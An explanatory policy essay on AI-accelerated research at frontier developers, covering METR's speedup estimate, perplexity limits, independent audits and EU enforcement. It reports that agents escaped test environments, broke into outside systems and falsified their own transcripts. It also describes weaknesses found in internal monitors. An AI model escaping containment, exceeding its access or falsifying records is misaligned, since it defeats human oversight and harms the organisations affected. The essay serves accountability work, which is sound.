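A company whose AI speeds up its research may reach the next level of capability before its safeguards are ready, or before a regulator has written tests for that level. Public information on this speedup is poor, and the best outside study so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff also had survey results but lacked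 unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

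When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling much more than the second.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. A regulator that tracked only compute would therefore have missed most of the acceleration.

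Readers cannot judge much of this for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In return, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

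Anthropic's reason is serious. Data that explain why one company's research has sped up could show another how to do the same, which would defeat the purpose of the disclosure. But withholding such data can leave the public less well informed, as Anthropic's own reports show. In August, the company said in its public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public version would probably have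 pictured something well short of a doubling.

### Quarterly reports on automated research

ARI proposes giving the US government regular access to this kind of information. Every three months, each covered developer would file a confidential report on how far it had automated its AI research. If something material changed between reports, the developer would have to file another within four business days of discovering the change. ARI borrowed this from the rules for American public companies, which file quarterly accounts and report major events as they happen.

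The reports would centre on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute that goes to autonomous work. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. METR's (2026) criticism of a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic report supports this choice. METR wrote in May that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and wording, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them.

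Figures that an auditor can check may still measure the wrong thing. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work that AI does not speed up, and every project needs both in the same proportions. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could complete only twice as many projects. Thomas Kwa of METR has used similar reasoning to interpret figures for Anthropic's code output. If the company in this example reported far more than twice as much code, some of it would not contribute to research as the old code did. The share of compute is a better measure than lines of code, but it does not show whether the work was good.

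Developers would also have to report how much of the AI's work people review and whether the review is meaningful. ARI's test includes whether reviewers have enough time and information to assess the results, and whether they can and do step in before the company uses them. Otherwise, a company could have an employee approve thousands of changes a day and describe the work as supervised.

The government would publish an annual report on the whole industry, and the public would see only summaries of the parts on safety, evaluation and oversight. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. That protection should make companies more candid, because their lawyers would have reason to keep reports vague if a truthful one could get the company's next model blocked.

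The word "material" could cause the same trouble as "serious incidents" did in Europe's RubyGems case, because the company makes the initial decision about whether to report. The filings would also go only to the US government, so a government such as Australia's would see just the public summaries and the annual report unless the United States agreed to share more.

### Limits based on perplexity

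In late November the debate moved from what companies should report to whether they should agree to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use a measure called perplexity to compare their progress and set shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step, acknowledging that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

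Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, which researchers also call "pretraining loss". Lower values of both are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

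According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

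Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ".

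Their main argument for a shared limit is that without one, a cautious company falls behind. They say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

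Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning and developers can shift it by changing how they train or test a model. A loss limit would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the riskier way to make progress.

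The figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) bear out the first objection. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approx.) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

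A limit could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

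Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the objection about gaming with a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite, and it would pass any limit however capable it was. The three authors expect subtler versions to be harder to spot. A company might, for instance, have good reasons to change how it splits text into tokens or to train the model to predict several tokens at once.

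Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two published curves but not the loss values. This problem looks easier to solve. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set without much difficulty.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about research that companies would do but not use. A developer could keep finding better training methods while it waited below the limit, then catch up very quickly once the limit rose or if it decided to break the agreement. Someone might also steal the methods. They would therefore restrict work on pretraining methods as well as the training runs themselves. They still support a limit on perplexity alone, if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would gain time and create a standard that developers could improve.

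OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal. Kaplan wants to combine measures of overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He has also offered to share data with OpenAI and others. On the evidence so far, Kaplan is right that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss is much more useful to disclose than to use as a limit, because it revealed a sharp acceleration at OpenAI that a compute threshold could not have shown.

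The exchange also suggests that companies will disclose more when a competitor does. Developers rarely publish their loss curves, yet Anthropic published its own twelve days after OpenAI published its. Neither company has let outsiders check the figures in the way a binding limit would require. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to run extra training that might reveal abilities a company had hidden. That is much more access than METR had at Anthropic.

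## How does an independent audit of an AI developer work?

Suppose a developer says it monitors every AI agent working inside the company. An auditor would get a list of the agents, compare it with the monitoring records, and send test activity through the system to see whether it triggers an alarm. The auditor would then publish a conclusion that outsiders can use without seeing the records.

An audit, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it, requires deep but secure access to a company's non-public information. Few assessments so far fully match that definition. METR has done several of the deepest assessments, but it explained in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

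Testing only the finished model is not enough, because both of the 2026 breaches involved unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, though Apollo has an interest in that conclusion because it has taken steps to become an embedded evaluator, one that works inside developers.

A company's internal auditors can investigate the same matters, often sooner and with fewer restrictions. But they are employees, and the managers they criticise may decide what happens to the criticism. Outside reviewers can still use their work. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, its evidence included a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"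 section* (2026).

### From scope to follow-up

The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A single audit may cover only some of these, but they warn against judging a company by one component. For example, a monitoring system can work perfectly on the agents it covers while the riskiest agents run without it.

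The auditor then needs a standard to judge the company against, which can come from the law, good industry practice, or the company's own policies and public claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control.

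Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly answers this objection. It breaks its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, into eight numbered claims that a reviewer can examine one at a time. But one of them is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", and no existing test can settle that. Cotra's objection has much less force against factual claims, such as how many agents a company monitors or whether it tested a safeguard before relying on it, so auditors can start with those.

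Next, the auditor needs access. Depending on the scope, this can include a model's inner workings, the training process, how the company divides up its compute, records of its decisions and interviews with staff. Developers worry that this information will leak, and attackers do target evaluators. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR (2026) used for public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), published the month before the theft, already described security audits at least once a year and regular reviews of who had access to what.

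An audit may be more secure if evaluators work in the developer's offices rather than remotely. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that remote evaluators often need login credentials that travel over the internet, whereas on-site evaluators can use the company's own machines. But on-site evaluators may overhear things unrelated to the audit. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room and can read the relevant systems but not change them. AI developers could copy that arrangement fairly easily.

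Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures when gathering evidence, instead of only confirming figures the company has picked. An auditor who only confirms those figures can miss important gaps. For example, according to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic went unmonitored. But the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The figure may well have been accurate, so recalculating it would not have revealed this gap. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

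The company then reads a draft to correct factual errors. It will usually also want to remove secrets, and an unwelcome finding could be removed along with them. Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator keeps control of the text and tells readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions. METR already does something similar. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text points this out.

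Readers of the public report have to trust the evaluator's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose showing the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Governments in other countries may see only the public version, so the rules on redaction matter even more to them.

Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. A nervous company might be more willing to take part with such a clause, but it could also leave after seeing an unfavorable draft, which would make the limits on redaction nearly worthless.

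Companies also have legal reasons to be wary of audits. A US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will mostly have to bear this risk, because an audit that could never uncover anything embarrassing would be pointless. They also note that if audits stay voluntary, developers that agree to them take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid.

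A published audit finding can go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. If the company in the example replaced its monitoring system, an old conclusion about that system would no longer count. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, at intervals and again after a major release or a serious incident, and to use software to detect changes in between.

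The last step is to check whether the company acted on the findings. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, with a plan, and to report on progress. METR's follow-up to its review of Anthropic's February report was modest. It published the original review together with an updated one that accounted for Anthropic's changes to the report, and explained the differences in an appendix.

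### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

AAL-1 corresponds to the industry's best practice in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues published their paper. They recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best. Auditors at this end of the scale rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system.

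AAL-2 is recommended as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the cutting edge. At this level, the auditor sees more non-public information than at AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. In the monitoring example, an AAL-1 auditor might test the monitoring system and accept the company's list of agents. An AAL-2 auditor would probably also check that list against other records and ask engineers whether anything was missing.

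AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors at these levels would make fewer assumptions and cover the full range of the company's systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they could also rule out any deception by the company that could change their conclusion. This is much harder than finding no sign of deception, because the auditors would have to know, for instance, that the company was not running agents on a second computer cluster missing from its records.

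The scale could be particularly useful to governments deciding whether to accept one another's audits. An AAL-1 audit might be enough for a company a year behind the frontier. But a government that wanted proof that a rival state's developer was keeping a promise would need something like AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide.

### Seven questions about embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Charnock and colleagues focus on the risks from a developer's use of its own models. They set out seven questions that the evaluators and the developer should settle before the assessment begins.

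| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least these three |
| How do they gather information? | Through systems, staff and documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long does it last? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
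| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuous work, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, only that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
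| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually a government |

The first question is harder than it looks because each subject raises several more questions. For monitoring, evaluators would ask whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they detect harmful behaviour, and what happens after an alarm. A monitor that flags a dangerous action is of little use if a later filter discards the alert or a person reads it the next day. Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its own system.

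Security controls matter when monitoring fails. To test them, evaluators could instruct a capable model to try to break out of its closed environment, and time how long the company takes to notice. They could also check whether agents can obtain passwords or computing power that their tasks do not require. To assess alignment, they would look for behaviour such as deception throughout a model's development, and judge whether today's training methods are likely to work on stronger models.

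Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get anything else they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. A record of refusals would help readers of the final report, although the developer might want to redact that too.

Continuous auditing is expensive, and an evaluator who stays for years may come to share the company's point of view. Charnock and colleagues would accept flexible periodic reviews as a stopgap, with further checks after important events. But even a three-month gap between reviews may be too long, because monitoring systems change along with the models.

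The recommendation on escalation is the most cautious of the seven. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. They would go to a government only as the practice matures, and only if other means had failed. That may make developers more willing to take part, but the AI Office or an Australian minister would have to wait for the quarterly report to learn of a serious concern.

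### The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. The monitors missed some kinds of activity altogether and could be made to misjudge others.

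METR described one of the flaws as very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that embedding an auditor finds flaws remote testing would miss. But one person could look at only part of the system in three weeks, and METR's account of the exercise does not mention any check of what happened after the monitors raised an alarm.

The second pilot investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the Hugging Face incident. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on site at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries to study, far more than people could read in that time, so they gave much of the work to AI agents. These agents were often unreliable, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in usage credits.

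The investigators could question OpenAI's staff, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first was limited. But they could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They estimated that the transcripts were missing about 10% of the agents' activity. The agents had also learned to falsify some of their records, which affected roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

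Brundage and colleagues define the highest level of assurance as one where an auditor can rule out deception by the company. The OpenAI investigation suggests that auditors will also have to allow for deception by the models. Even if a company hands over all its records in good faith, an agent could have made some of them up.

METR later stress-tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses (*AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, Claims Journal, October 2026). Outsiders have now found such flaws at two of the leading developers. These findings don't show how many flaws remain, but they suggest that a company's own assurance about its monitoring is a poor basis for trust.

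### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. In the 186-page report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that a filter related to chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed it.

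On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well.

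This makes the agreement less reassuring. Good alignment may also keep a model's successor safe, but if a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance weakens with every new model. The report described the situation on 15 July, and METR published its review 97 days later. On METR's trend, time horizons would have nearly doubled in that time.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

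The review was slight for an audit. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither. The reviewers made small changes after the company commented but did not change their conclusions. If Anthropic had vetoed this critical review, the public might never have known it existed.

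### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

By then Anthropic had promised better terms, with its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committing the company in September to giving outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman then made a similar commitment to employee-like access for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which companies pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

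Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that six METR employees now have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and can publish their conclusions without a veto. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

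A week later, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Gyges (2026) had already answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and any authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, who usually have to step aside if they have lived with or dated the people they are auditing.

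Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the October terms, which meet part of the criticism. An evaluator that can publish freely has some power even without legal authority, since it can tell the public what it found or that the company has cut off its access. But Gyges is right that the company can end the arrangement. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

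Who pays for the audit is a separate problem. METR took no payment for its study of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture and will pay it. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic concedes pooled or government funding would be better.

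On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 signatories published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators keep full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings and have no other significant business with the company. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If that work includes a lot of business with Anthropic, the partnership would be hard to reconcile with the last condition. The signatories also want several organisations inside each company, free to say where they disagree, which would make it harder for a developer to rely on one friendly evaluator.

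Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum, a group of twelve research organisations, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The paper describes how people move between these organisations, the AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety work. The head of one member organisation, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Some of the people proposing the rules also work for evaluators: *Frontier AI Auditing* has three co-authors at METR and two at Apollo Research. These ties don't prove that a finding is biased, and METR's reviews of Anthropic have not been flattering. But the ties matter more here than in a field where anyone could repeat the test, because readers who can't see the evidence have to judge the evaluator.

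Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in the forum's detailed standard on independence. The check on evaluators' employment does not cover recent jobs at the company, past consulting or pending job offers, and an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. This problem would affect METR even if it never accepted any money, because it could not do this kind of work without access.

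Other fields have dealt with some of these problems. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and they want standard contracts so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would accredit auditors and could withdraw accreditation for poor work, much as an American board oversees the accountants who audit public companies.

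A pooled fund would help only if someone other than the developer also chose the auditor. Otherwise an auditor that wanted more work would still have to please the company. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but it lets them choose which one. Auditors would also need a right of access that did not depend on the company's goodwill, or they would still have a reason to please it in the hope of being invited back.

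But stricter rules would shrink a pool of evaluators that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already considers small. Six evaluators at each of six developers would be 36 people, as many as worked in the AI Office's evaluation unit when its powers took effect. Many people who know how to examine a frontier developer learned by working for or alongside one, so excluding everyone with past ties would remove much of the expertise. A waiting period of about a year, with full disclosure, seems a better compromise until there are more auditors.

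## What can the European Union already compel?

Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand access to a developer's systems comparable to what Anthropic voluntarily gives METR, and a developer that refuses can be fined. These powers are strongest over models on sale in the EU. Lawyers disagree about whether they extend to the escapes of models during internal tests in the summer of 2026.

### Duties and the Code of Practice

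The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, normally those that reach the EU's compute threshold. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on, according to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents among the risks.

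Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough, or how many days a company has to report an incident "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way.

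Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model, the risks the developer examined, the test results and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must update the report if that reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. Because models improve so quickly, the requirement to update when the reasoning no longer holds will often matter more than the six-month deadline.

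The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. If the portal had been European and the breach had counted as serious, a five-day deadline would have expired on 17 August, more than three weeks before the company emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to regulators, and the Code does not require developers to warn the organisation whose system the model broke into.

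Developers that sign must have independent outside evaluators assess their models, in addition to running their own tests. The developer chooses the evaluators, who must have expertise in the risk concerned and good information security, and must agree to protect trade secrets.

It may do without them in two cases. One is when the new model is at least as safe as an earlier model whose risks were acceptable. To qualify, the new model must create no new ways of causing harm, score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, and have no other known difference that would make it riskier. A company's new flagship would rarely qualify, because the point of releasing it is usually that it scores higher.

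The other exception applies when a developer starts looking for outside evaluators early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and still finds nobody qualified. It can proceed without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. With so few qualified evaluators, this exception could become common. The developer has to justify the lack of outside evaluators in its model report, so the AI Office can at least see how hard it looked.

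By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list.

### From a request for documents to a fine

The duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only encourage companies to comply. According to EUbusiness, the plan for that year was for the AI Office to work closely with providers, especially those that had signed the Code. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

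The AI Office would normally begin with a request for information under Article 91. If a developer reports that its new model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, the Office can ask for the test results, the settings the developer used and anything else needed to check the claim.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the Commission to evaluate the model. The Commission can also evaluate it to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts who advise the AI Office. In the example, evaluators could give the model better tools and more time than the developer did, and see whether it still fails.

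Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which would help keep their test questions secret. On paper, this goes well beyond the access METR had for its study of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

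The regulation also addresses a weakness of voluntary audits by having the Commission appoint the outside experts, while the developer can only raise objections. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any staff or resources shared with AI companies and any contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, but if the Commission treated them strictly, it would struggle to use organisations such as METR, which know the developers' systems best.

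If the evaluation showed that the model could carry out the attack after all, the Commission could require stronger safeguards under Article 93. It could also restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

Fines under Article 101 come last and can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can impose a fine without proving that a model is dangerous. Refusing a request for information is itself an offence, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

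Before it imposes a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It generally has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step, even a request for documents, restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

These procedures would be far too slow for a model that posed an immediate danger, so the European Commission gave itself the power to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market.

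### The first requests

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026. The date fits the Commission's account. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. Reports of requests in October concern a separate inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic.

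*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv, the questions to these companies were about copyright, so the safety inquiry was narrower than that number suggests. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries.

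The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them for months. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

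The requests were titled "Simple request for information". If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to raise a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

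dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The inquiry concerns the Hugging Face break-in and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

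*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's questions to the two companies, though it is unclear whether they belong to the October request or a later one. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

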